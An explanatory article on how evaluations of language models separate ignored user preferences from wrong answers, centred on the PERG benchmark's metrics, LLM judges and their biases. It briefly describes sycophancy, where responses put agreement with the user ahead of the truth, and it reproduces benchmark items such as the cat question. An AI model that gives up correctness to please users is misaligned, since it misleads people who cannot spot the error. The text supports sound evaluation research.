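# Telling an ignored preference from a wrong answer when evaluating language models

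## What it means to miss a preference and what it means to answer wrongly

People ask language models for facts and also say how they want them delivered, such as briefly, with examples, or without jargon. Several commercial assistants let users save these preferences and apply them to every conversation. A model can give the right answer but ignore the preference, or it can give a wrong answer to a question that it gets right when no preference is stated. These failures have different causes and affect users differently, and fixing one can make the other worse, so evaluators need to tell them apart.

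*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong answer. The question is "How many times can a cat die?" and the model has three options: a cat can die nine times, a cat has nine lives, or a cat can only die once. With no preference in the prompt, the model dismisses the nine lives as folklore and correctly picks "only once". When the researchers tell it that the user prefers answers with context and background information, it picks "A cat has nine lives". It then explains that the phrase is a popular saying and not a scientific fact, which rules out the option it chose, and describes a cat that falls off a shelf, gets out of a fight and dodges a car.

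In an invented example of the opposite failure, a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and adds, "Keep it to one sentence, please." The model replies that water boils at 100 °C, then writes four paragraphs on air pressure, cooking at altitude and the history of the Celsius scale. Everything in the reply is true, but it ignores the user's request for one sentence.

### Preference, correctness and the baseline run

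A *preference* here is a user's stated wish about how an answer is presented (its length, tone, examples or format) that should not change which answer is correct. Okite and colleagues built this condition into their data when they had a language model write preferences to go with factual questions. They told the model that a preference may affect how the answer is presented or explained but should not affect the final answer. They also wanted each preference to be general enough to fit many questions, as "I prefer straightforward and concise responses" does.

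Okite and colleagues class "Solve these equations by substitution" as a constraint rather than a preference. The case is less obvious than it looks, because substitution and elimination lead to the same solution, so the instruction, like a request for brevity, leaves the correct answer unchanged. However, it determines how the problem must be solved. An editor could shorten a finished solution or put it into plainer words without redoing any mathematics, but turning an elimination into a substitution means solving the problem again.

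Models also handle the two kinds of request differently. In *SciMIF*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added requirements to 2,527 science questions and sorted the requirements into ten groups, separating method and procedure from format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 98% of the requirements about method and 51% of those about format. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, satisfied 98% and 71%. A single score combining method and format would hide this difference.

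A wish to hear something false is a separate case. One test instruction in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tells the model to answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, so the model cannot both follow the instruction and answer correctly. Users can also push a model toward a wrong answer without asking for one, by stating what they believe. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), statements of the user's opinion cut accuracy by about 14 percentage points on philosophy questions and 15 on law questions, averaged over several models. Adding personal context about the user changed those figures by only about a point. Such pressure on the content of the answer is a serious problem, but it is absent from the cat question, where the user asked for background and had no stake in the claim about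 nine lives.

A format preference can conflict with correctness, as when a user demands a "yes or no" answer to a question whose correct answer is "it depends on the dose."

*Correctness* means agreement with an accepted answer. This is easiest to check with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. The cat question comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Okite and colleagues combined their preferences with questions from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks to make a new benchmark, PERG. They grade a response by the option it selects, so the cat response counts as wrong despite its sensible remark about popular sayings.

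In the *baseline run*, the same model gets the same question with no preference stated. Without this run, a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the model may not know the right one. Okite and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing at random from the likely ones. This removes most of the randomness from a comparison between two runs, but the runs still differ in more than the preference, because adding it also makes the prompt longer and changes its wording.

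Checking whether a response followed a preference is harder than checking an option letter. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's response. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. The cat response shows why this grading takes judgement. The prompt stated a preference for context and background, but Okite and colleagues' caption describes it as a preference for practical examples. The model gave a line about a popular saying and then three narrow escapes, presented as a practical example. Readers could disagree about whether this response complied or narrowly fell short.

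A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before answering. A request about length or explanation can change how much of that reasoning the model writes, and so can affect the answer as well as its presentation.

### Four possible outcomes

Correctness and preference-following are separate yes-or-no questions about one response, which gives four combinations.

| | Preference followed | Preference not followed |
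|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | Full success: the right answer in the form the user wanted | Set-aside response: the right answer in some other form |
| **Answer wrong** | Followed but wrong: a false answer in the form the user wanted | Double failure: a false answer in some other form |

Other researchers have arrived at the same grid but use different names. Shen and colleagues use plain descriptions such as "Correct but Violated", and argue that a single notion of correctness hides two distinct abilities. In their tests, every model gave correct answers that met all the requirements on fewer than 30% of questions. About 20% of responses were correct but broke a requirement, and for several models more than 30% met the requirements but were scientifically wrong. These results are poor partly because one question could carry several requirements, and violating any of them meant failing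 it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses "style mismatch" for a response with the right content in a style the user had explicitly objected to, which is the same as a set-aside response.

A correct response that ignores the user's preference wastes time, or is less comfortable or harder to use. Four unwanted paragraphs are a nuisance, and a correct figure in the wrong format may be useless to a program that has to read it. But the user can usually see the fault and ask again. When a response follows the preference but is wrong, a user who asked because they did not know the answer has little chance of spotting the error, and the tailored delivery may make it more convincing. A response that fails in both ways wastes the user's effort on both counts, though its obvious disregard for the request might make the user suspicious.

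Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much people mind wrong answers and missed preferences, using about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous responses and pick one. An LLM judge scored every response for accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect on choices, mostly at the low end of the scale. In the fitted model, a user with average tastes picks a response scored 7 over an otherwise identical one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but picks a 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time. A large difference in style can therefore matter as much as the gap between a decent answer and a flawless one, but much less than the gap between a decent answer and a bad one.

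Unmet preferences are also hard to see in averages. In the same estimates, only 9% of users prefer shorter responses, so a model tuned to please the typical user will annoy someone who asks for one sentence. Fradkin and colleagues also tried writing a user's tastes into the prompt of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and predicted that the user would choose the resulting response over the model's ordinary one 68% of the time. This is a rough measure of what a user loses when a model disregards such a request, and it is based on simulated users rather than new votes. The votes probably understate the harm of wrong answers, since voters can only penalise the errors they notice.

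### Why one score is not enough

Suppose two models both answered the same 100 questions correctly in the baseline run, and each now answers them again with a preference attached. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome with the preference stated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and followed | 80 | 80 |
| Correct, not followed | 2 | 17 |
| Wrong, followed | 17 | 2 |
| Wrong, not followed | 1 | 1 |

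A combined score that counts only full successes gives both models 80. But Model A now gets 18 questions wrong that it used to get right, while Model B gets 3 wrong and mostly fails by ignoring what users asked for. A hospital choosing a model to answer staff questions about drugs would want B. A company whose software can read only one output format might well want A, if it had another way to catch errors.

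Scoring only one dimension is worse. B wins on correctness by 97 to 82, but that score hides its neglect of preferences. If only preference-following is scored, A wins by the same margin, and the result doesn't show the 18 right answers it lost because a preference was attached. Okite and colleagues make this complaint about earlier tests of personalization, which mostly measured whether a response suited the user and didn't check whether it was true.

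The reverse omission occurs in tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In the instruction-following tasks of *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents, 30.6% of failed attempts violated an instruction but passed every check on the end result and the final response, so an evaluator who looked only at results would have passed them. This figure is not a rate of ignored preferences, because the instructions include rules about procedure as well as presentation. However, instructions about what to say and how to format it were among those that models violated most.

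### Two names, and what they leave open

The names for the two failures come from PERG. A *breakage error* is a question that the model answers correctly in the baseline run but wrongly once the user states a preference. An *alignment failure* is a response that does not follow a relevant stated preference. In AI research, "alignment" more often refers to whether a system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. From here on, the word has only its narrower PERG sense. For example, writing four paragraphs when the user asked for one sentence is an alignment failure, but it does not imply anything about the model's values.

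Alignment failures and breakage errors can overlap. A double failure is an alignment failure, and it is also a breakage error if the baseline answer was correct. In the invented figures, Model A has 18 breakage errors and 3 alignment failures but only 20 faulty responses, because one response is both. Since an alignment failure can include a wrong answer, the term is wider than "set-aside response", which requires a correct answer.

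Okite and colleagues' example of an alignment failure shows how easily the distinction between an ignored preference and a wrong answer can be lost. The user dislikes explanations overloaded with technical terms. The model answers a question about gases by stating the ideal gas law, calling volume the dependent variable and rearranging the equation. It missed the preference, but the example doesn't include a correct answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the model also answered wrongly.

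The larger difficulty is establishing the model's motive. In that illustration, Okite and colleagues define an alignment failure by the model's behaviour, which is to answer as though it had received no preference. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say the model disregards what the user asked for "for the sake of ensuring correctness". The four-way table holds no evidence for that motive. It can show that a response was correct and did not follow the preference, but not that the model ignored the preference in order to be correct.

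The same thing happens in the opposite corner of the grid, where a response follows the preference but gives a wrong answer. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this cell "sycophancy" and describes it as a model putting agreement with the user ahead of the truth. But to produce test examples for the cell, the researchers gave a model a wrong option and told it to explain that option in terms of the user's interests. The resulting responses fit the label even though the wrong answers came from the researchers' instructions and the model didn't choose to please anyone at the expense of accuracy.

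The boiling-water reply could have run past one sentence for several reasons. Training may have left the model with a habit of long answers that a single request does not overcome. The request may have had no effect on the output at all. Or the model may have continued because a bare "100 °C" would mislead a reader who lives on a mountain. Only the last is a *protective set-aside*, a response in which the model does not follow a preference because doing so would put the correctness of its answer at risk. All three produce the same text, so separating them takes a further experiment, such as making the model answer in one sentence and seeing whether it still gets the temperature right.

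## How the PERG benchmark scores correctness and preference-following together

For PERG, Okite and colleagues gave a range of language models the same questions with and without a stated preference. They reported how often a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it, how often it failed to follow the preference, and how often at least one of these happened. They did not report the share of responses in each cell of the four-way grid, but it can be calculated from those three rates by subtraction.

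### The questions and the preferences

PERG has 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three older benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, supplies 5,170. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, supplies 1,221, and TruthfulQA supplies 817. Because MMLU makes up 72% of the total, an overall PERG score mostly reflects performance on exam questions. The researchers used 21 MMLU subjects that demand a lot of reasoning, from abstract algebra to professional law. They left out the rest to limit the cost of having a model judge every response.

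Each question has one accepted answer, but some are more clearly correct than others. An MMLU question describes a man with Marfan syndrome and tearing chest pain, and the accepted diagnosis is aortic dissection. A CommonsenseQA question asks, "What would I be doing while going to work and walking?" The accepted answer is "listen to radio", although "walk" is also an option. If a model switched from "listen to radio" to "walk" after the user asked for concise answers, PERG would count a breakage error, though few readers would say the user had been misinformed.

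Okite and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write preferences based on 100 sample questions from each source. One researcher read them and kept the most general: 11 for MMLU, 14 for TruthfulQA and 12 for CommonsenseQA. The lists overlap, so the paper gives 20 different wordings in all. Some are for clarity or brevity, and others are for background, examples, creativity or a structured explanation. A typical one is "I dislike responses that are without examples or illustrations."

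Each question then got one preference from its source's list, with the preferences spread evenly, so each MMLU preference covers about 470 questions and each TruthfulQA preference about 58. This requires far fewer model runs than trying every preference on every question. As a check, the researchers tried every combination on two models and found about the same average accuracy, but they did not make the same comparison for breakage rates.

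PERG calls these preferences "relevant", but the researchers chose them because they were general, and spread them evenly across the questions without matching them to individual ones. A request for real-life scenarios suits a question about falling objects better than one about abstract algebra. Some alignment failures may therefore be cases where the preference barely applied to the question.

### Two runs of each question

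In both runs, the model gets the question, lettered options, and a request to pick the best one. In the second run, its instructions also include the preference, followed by the sentence "Tailor your answer to their preference." This amounts to an order to use the preference, so it puts more pressure on the model than a user's passing remark would.

One problem is to find the integer that gives 277 when multiplied by four and increased by five. In the baseline run, Mistral-7B, a small open model, subtracts 5, divides 272 by 4 and correctly gets 68. When the user prefers straightforward and concise responses, it first gives the answer as 62, then writes the right equation and gives 62 as the solution. The response is short, as the user wanted, but the answer is wrong, so it belongs in the "followed but wrong" cell.

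To grade correctness at scale, the researchers trained another copy of Mistral-7B to extract the chosen option from each response. It was 99.5% accurate on test examples. When a response names no option, GPT-4o mini matches the response's wording to one. GPT-4o mini also rates how well each response follows the preference on a scale from 1 to 5, and a response rated 3 or more counts as following it.

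### The four formulas

Let *N* be the number of questions that a model answers correctly in the baseline run. Once the preference is stated, the responses to those *N* questions fall into four groups:

- *F*: correct and followed (full success)
- *S*: correct but not followed (set-aside response)
- *W*: wrong but followed
- *D*: wrong and not followed (double failure)

A fifth group, *G*, lies outside *N*. It contains the questions that the model got wrong in the baseline run and right with the preference. PERG's four measures are then:

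| Measure | Definition | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage rate | 1 minus the share of the *N* questions still answered correctly | (*W* + *D*) / *N* |
| Alignment failure | 1 minus the share of the *N* responses that follow the preference | (*S* + *D*) / *N* |
| Robustness error | 1 minus the share of the *N* responses that are both correct and followed | (*S* + *W* + *D*) / *N* |
| Performance variation | 1 minus (questions right in both runs ÷ questions right in at least one run) | 1 − (*F* + *S*) / (*N* + *G*) |

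Lower is better for all four. When the prompt contains no relevant preference, a response only has to be correct.

The first three measures leave out questions that the model got wrong in the baseline run, because a preference cannot break an answer that was already wrong. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, restricts its robustness score in the same way, to separate robustness from basic ability at the task. It changes the wording or layout of a question without changing its meaning, then counts how often the model gets wrong a question it had answered correctly. With one change per question, the score has the same formula as the breakage rate.

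*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also defines an error as an answer that is right without information about the user and wrong with it. In that paper, the information is a history of earlier conversations, which may contain claims that bear on the answer. Its error rates therefore may not apply to PERG, even though the definition does.

The restriction is less obviously necessary for alignment failure, since a judge can check whether a response is brief or contains an example even if the model never knew the answer. It gives all three rates the same denominator, so they can be combined, but it also means that PERG gives no figures for preference-following on the questions that are hardest for a model.

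It also means that each model has its own set of questions. A strong model's set includes difficult questions that a weak model never answered correctly and so cannot start getting wrong, while a weak model's set may contain more lucky guesses. A difference of a point or two between models is therefore weak evidence that one handles preferences better.

### From three rates to four outcomes

Because alignment failure includes *D*, it overstates how often a model gives a correct answer in a form the user didn't want. Subtraction removes the overlap:

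- Set-aside responses = robustness error − breakage rate
- Wrong but followed = robustness error − alignment failure
- Double failures = breakage rate + alignment failure − robustness error

In the first line, robustness error counts every faulty response and breakage counts every wrong one, so the difference is the faulty responses with correct answers. The second line works the same way for preferences. In the third, adding the two rates counts each double failure twice, and subtracting robustness error leaves each counted once.

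The invented Model A from the previous section has a breakage rate of 18%, an alignment failure rate of 3% and a robustness error of 20%. The formulas give 2% for correct answers that ignore the preference, 17% for wrong answers that follow it and 1% for wrong answers that ignore it, which matches the model's table.

### Results with one relevant preference

The next table covers the zero-shot runs, in which the prompt contains no worked examples. The first three columns of figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The last three were calculated here with the formulas above, and Okite and colleagues do not report them. All figures are percentages of the questions the model answered correctly in the baseline run.

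| Model | Breakage rate | Alignment failure | Robustness error | Set aside (calculated) | Wrong but followed (calculated) | Both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 5.6 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.6 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
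| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 10.6 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8 | 7.6 | 20.9 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 18.4 | 7.8 | 23.2 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 3.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3 | 12.9 | 26.1 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 16.7 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 3.7 |
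| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.4 | 33.8 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 4.9 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 | 19.5 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 6.8 |

The published rates are rounded to one decimal place, so a share calculated from them can be off by 0.1 percentage points or slightly more. This hardly matters for most models, but GPT-4.1's 0.2% represents only a handful of responses.

In every row, wrong answers that followed the preference are more common than answers that set it aside. GPT-4.1 almost always followed the preference, and nearly all its failures were wrong answers. Llama3-70B had a breakage rate similar to GPT-4.1's but set aside the preference on 3.4% of questions, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained to reason at length before it answers, often failed in both ways.

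Counting responses that are both wrong and ignore the preference separately can change how models rank. Qwen3-32B has a slightly higher alignment failure rate than Gemma-2-27B, 3.6% against 3.3%. But half of the Qwen responses that ignored the preference were also wrong, so it gave fewer set-aside responses, which are correct but ignore the preference, at 1.8% against 2.3%.

The combined score can hide a change in the kind of failure. Janus-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained on a wide variety of user preferences, has nearly the same robustness error as Mistral-7B. It has less breakage but more alignment failure, which is odd given its training. Qwen3-32B's optional thinking mode, in which it works through a question before responding, cut its breakage rate from 19.6% to 10.6% but raised set-aside responses from 1.8% to 6.3%. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from thinking, and its breakage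 rate rose by two points.

Okite and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. In the table, robustness error falls with size among the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, by 57% for Llama. Qwen3 is an exception. Without thinking, the 32B model has a slightly higher robustness error than the 8B model and a breakage rate three points higher.

Breakage also depends on the questions. Llama3-70B lost 3.1% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA, 6.0% on MMLU and 7.3% on CommonsenseQA. TruthfulQA had the lowest breakage for every model except GPT-4.1, whose rates on the three sources were all between 4% and 5.1%. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate for a company whose users mostly ask short questions about common misconceptions.

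In all 15 rows, responses that did not follow the preference were wrong more often than those that did. Llama3-70B answered wrongly in about 23% of its unfollowed responses, compared with 5% of its followed ones. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the figures were 26% and 15%. The PERG totals therefore do not support the suggestion that models generally ignore preferences to keep their answers correct. If that were the usual reason, unfollowed responses should be right at least as often as followed ones. Models may still ignore preferences for this reason in some cases, because a hard question could make a model both miss the preference and answer wrongly, which would hide the effect in the averages.

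### Answers gained as well as lost

A model can also get a question right with a preference that it got wrong without one. Breakage ignores these gains, and performance variation includes them. Llama3-70B has a performance variation of 9.8%, GPT-4.1 8.5% and DeepSeek-R1-70B 30.5%. A single figure of this kind doesn't reveal which way the answers changed, but combining it with the breakage rate does:

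*G* / *N* = (1 − breakage rate) / (1 − performance variation) − 1

This figure, also calculated here, is the number of answers gained as a share of the questions the model answered correctly at baseline. For every 100 such questions, Llama3-70B lost 5.6 correct answers and gained about 4.7. GPT-4.1 lost 5.0 and gained 3.8. Mistral-7B lost 26 and gained only 13, so preferences made it much less accurate overall.

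DeepSeek-R1-70B lost about 17 and gained 20, so it was slightly more accurate with a preference than without one. Janus and the thinking version of Qwen3-32B also gained more than they lost. Some of the apparent gains may come from baseline responses that the graders could not read. Even so, a high breakage rate does not mean preferences lowered a model's overall accuracy.

Guessing could produce much of this movement. Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 800 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It guesses 100 correctly, so it starts with 500 right answers. If any change to the prompt makes it guess again at random, it will on average lose 75 of those 100 correct guesses and gain 75 of the 300 it missed. Its breakage rate is then 15%, although the preference has not changed what it knows. Llama3-8B lost 16.8 and gained about 16.0 per 100, close to this pattern. PERG's formulas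 cannot distinguish a model that guesses again from one that a preference helps on some questions and harms on others.

### Limits of the figures

The models date from 2023 to 2025 and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, GPT and Gemma families. None are Claude or Gemini models. To save money, Okite and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on a random 3,000 questions instead of the full set. At that sample size, a 5% breakage rate has a standard error of at least 0.4 percentage points, so GPT-4.1's 5.0% and Llama3-70B's 5.6% are too close to rank.

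Multiple choice makes grading easier, but most users don't supply a list of options. The researchers ran one test without them, using Llama3-8B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that require a written solution. The breakage rate was 23.8%, alignment failure 46.6% and robustness error 56.5%. By the same subtraction, 32.7% of responses were correct but ignored the preference, 9.9% were wrong but followed it, and 13.9% were wrong and ignored it. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, this model's responses were wrong but followed the preference three times as often as they were correct but ignored it. MATH also differs from PERG in subject and difficulty, and the test covered only one model, but the result is a good reason not to assume that breakage is the more common failure in ordinary use.

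Some statements in the paper don't match its appendix table. The text gives Janus's alignment failure as 16%, but the table gives 19.5%. The text also puts it 8% above Mistral-7B's, which is closer to the table's gap of 7.1 points than to the 3.6 points that 16% would imply. A caption lists Llama3-70B as the model with the lowest performance variation, although both GPT-4.1 models have lower figures. The paper refers to fourteen models, but its list includes Mistral-7B twice. The table has 15 rows for 13 distinct models because each Qwen3 model appears with and without thinking. These errors don't change the broad findings, but anyone quoting PERG should use the numbers in the appendix table.

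There appears to be no published replication of PERG on models released in 2026. Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, which are no newer than PERG's. The closest test on newer models is in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For some of the 13, the researchers compared accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a set of school mathematics problems with and without a user profile. The profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. It described traits such as the user's age, profession, health and emotional state, so the test didn't cover requests for brevity or examples.

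A fall in accuracy is also a net figure. On a hundred questions, accuracy falls by four points for a model that loses ten right answers and gains six, and by the same amount for a model that loses four and gains none. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that information about a user can still cause newer models to lose some right answers, but they don't include a breakage rate to compare with PERG's.

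## How evaluators decide whether a preference was followed

An alignment failure rate depends on how evaluators decide whether a response followed a preference. A short program can check a word limit, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether an explanation is easy to understand, and their mistakes affect the score.

### Rules that a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023, uses only instructions that a program can check. It has about 500 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. It also gives a lenient score by repeating each check after removing extras such as asterisks for bold type or an opening line like "Sure, here is your answer." IFBench, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2025, added 58 constraints. Many models that did well on IFEval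 did much worse on these.

These checks give the same result every time, and a word counter's result doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. But neither benchmark tests whether the content is true, so an evaluator who wants the four-way grid has to add the rules to factual questions and include a baseline run.

Programs also apply a rule literally. A program that checks for a one-sentence reply by counting full stops might split "Water boils at approx. 100 °C" in two and fail a response that a reader would accept. It would also pass a single 200-word sentence.

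PERG uses an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, because none of its 20 preferences sets a number or bans a particular word. For "straightforward and concise", a program could measure length but not whether an explanation was straightforward. For "I prefer responses that capture emotional nuances", there is nothing obvious to count.

### What PERG's judge sees and does

For each question, the judge receives the user's prompt, the preference, the model's baseline response and its response with the preference stated. Its instructions are to rate how well the second response follows the preference, "regardless of factual correctness or answer quality". It writes one short sentence of explanation and then gives a score:

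- 1: the response does not follow the preference at all
- 2: it acknowledges the preference but does not meaningfully follow it
- 3: it makes a moderate or partial attempt
- 4: it makes a clear effort and mostly succeeds
- 5: it follows the preference fully

Comparing a response with the baseline helps the judge assess relative qualities such as brevity, but it causes problems when the baseline already satisfied the preference. Suppose a model answers the boiling-water question in one sentence without being asked, and gives the same sentence when the user requests one. A judge would give the second response a 5 if scoring compliance but a 1 if scoring change. PERG's prompt allows both readings because it introduces the task as assessing how well a model "adjusts its response" but then has the judge rate how well the response follows the preference.

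Compliance matters more to the user, who gets the kind of response they wanted, but it doesn't show that the request had any effect. If 70 of 100 responses were easy to understand when no preference was stated, a model that ignored every request for easy explanations would still appear to follow 70 of them. An evaluator can separate compliance from the effect of the request by judging whether each response is easy to understand on its own, both with and without the stated preference. If the count rises from 70 to 80 when users state the preference, the failure rate is 20%, and stating the preference raised compliance by ten percentage points.

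### Where to draw the line

Okite and colleagues chose the cut-off after reading 100 rated examples. They judged that responses scored 1 or 2 had missed the preference and that those scored 3 to 5 had followed it. A partial attempt therefore counts as a success.

An invented example shows how this choice affects the results. A model answers 100 questions correctly in the baseline run. With a preference stated, 6 of its responses score 1 or 2, and 2 of those are wrong. Another 14 score 3, including 2 wrong answers, and the remaining 80 score 4 or 5, including 6 wrong answers.

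| Measure | Followed means 3 or more | Followed means 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage rate | 10% | 10% |
| Alignment failure | 6% | 20% |
| Robustness error | 14% | 26% |
| Correct, not followed | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong, followed | 8% | 6% |
| Wrong, not followed | 2% | 4% |

Breakage stays at 10% because it depends only on the answers. Alignment failure more than triples. Set-aside responses go from half as common as wrong answers that followed the preference to more than twice as common. Some of PERG's models had fewer set-aside responses than wrong answers that followed the preference, but they too might have had more under a stricter cut-off.

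The scores also depend on the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges marked essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their severity varied by 219 points, although their scores all correlated about equally well with the reference marks. A harsher judge could therefore raise PERG's alignment failure rates even if the responses stayed the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the description of each level the same. After the scores were converted back, the reversal still affected every judge's scores to some degree.

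### Agreement with human raters

To validate the judge, Okite and colleagues sampled 200 of their best-performing model's responses from across the judge's different scores. Four authors rated each response independently and, like the judge, they were told to ignore factual correctness. Cohen's kappa between the judge's ratings and the majority vote was 0.85.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

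κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the humans each marked half of the 200 responses as followed, they would agree on about 100 by chance, and a kappa of 0.85 would mean 15 disagreements. If each marked 90% as followed, they would agree on about 164 by chance, and the same kappa would mean only about five disagreements.

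This is strong agreement, but it doesn't make small differences between models reliable. GPT-4.1's alignment failure rate of 0.6% suggests that the judge rarely failed the model's responses by mistake, since such mistakes would have raised the rate. The rate doesn't show how many poor responses the judge passed.

The sample is also weak evidence of whether the judge ignored correctness. A best-performing model probably gave few wrong answers, so the judge could have treated wrong answers unfairly and still agreed with the humans on most of the 200.

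### How one grade can affect the other

Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's overall impression influences scores for separate qualities. LLM judges may have a similar problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judging, cites earlier evidence that these judges often confuse distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges as Raters* had inconclusive results for essays. In its planned comparison, the judges' halo effect was at least as large as that of trained humans, but a closer comparison found no credible excess.

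PERG shows its judge a baseline response beside the new one, and the baseline is correct for every question counted in the alignment failure rate. A wrong new answer therefore conflicts with the baseline, which gives the judge a clue about correctness. The judge may then mark down the wrong answer's style despite its instructions.

If the judge sometimes marks wrong answers as unfollowed when they did follow the preference, that could produce part of a pattern in the PERG results, where responses that missed the preference were wrong more often than those that followed it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong, and 10% of both the right and the wrong answers miss the preference. If the judge also marks 10 of the 90 wrong answers that followed the preference as unfollowed, 18% of the "unfollowed" responses will be wrong, compared with 9% of the "followed" ones. This error would explain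 the whole gap for Llama3-70B only if the judge made it on about 15% of the wrong answers that followed the preference. That rate is high, but the validation doesn't rule it out.

No published study appears to measure how often a wrong answer lowers a preference score. An evaluator could measure this by editing responses to name a different option without changing their style. If the preference scores then fall, correctness is affecting them.

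Style can also influence the correctness grade. This is less of a concern in PERG, which grades the chosen option, than when an LLM judge grades written answers, since such judges tend to favour longer ones. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions to be brief made many models worse at resisting misinformation. Three LLMs had graded each response by majority vote, and they might simply have been penalising short answers. The researchers therefore reviewed 50 responses to concise instructions and 50 to ordinary ones by hand, and found three grading errors in each group.

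Three errors in 50 are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 17%. Biased grading is therefore unlikely to explain the largest drops in performance, which reached 20%, but a bias of a few points is still possible.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, checked whether a judge was reacting to formatting. The judge scored models' writing lower when they had to produce LaTeX, a typesetting language full of visible commands. The researchers stripped out the commands and had the judge grade the remaining prose. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points with the markup and 7.8 without it, so the markup did not explain the loss. Qwen3-8B's loss shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1, which suggests that the markup accounted for perhaps a quarter of it. Stripping the commands cannot correct for other differences, such as length or the order of the material.

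Programs can make this mistake too. Lee and colleagues used a program to check mathematics answers. Of the responses that an LLM judge accepted, the program rejected 3.3% of the plain ones and 10.5% of those in Markdown, a simple formatting language.

### How well judges assess the use of personal information

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of judges in this area. It contains 403 scenarios in which a user's earlier conversations include information that should, or should not, affect the next response. Each scenario has one appropriate response and one with a deliberate error. The judge reads the history and one response, then decides whether the response uses the information properly, uses too little of it, or uses information that should not apply.

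In one scenario, the user wants a gift for their father that costs under $80 and works with Android. The faulty response recommends Android-compatible devices costing $129 to $249. It looks personalised because it meets one of the two requirements.

Liu and colleagues tested five judges and published separate results for four. "Errors recognised" are errors whose kind the judge identified correctly, and "false alarms" are appropriate responses that the judge called faulty.

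| Judge | Errors recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 2.5% |

The choice of judge could greatly change an evaluation's result. If 10% of an assistant's responses misused personal information, then at these rates Kimi K2.5 would flag nearly 30% of all responses and Qwen3-32B would flag about 5%.

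The judges were weakest where a response neglected information it should have used, which is the error closest to ignoring a preference. On 36 such cases, two human annotators each recognised 94.4%, while the best of the four judges recognised 63.9%. Across the full benchmark, the five judges mislabelled 26.6% of these responses as the opposite error, using information that should not apply. Humans recognised only 56.3% of the cases where a response did make that opposite error, compared with 70% for Kimi K2.5, although Kimi also raised far more false alarms.

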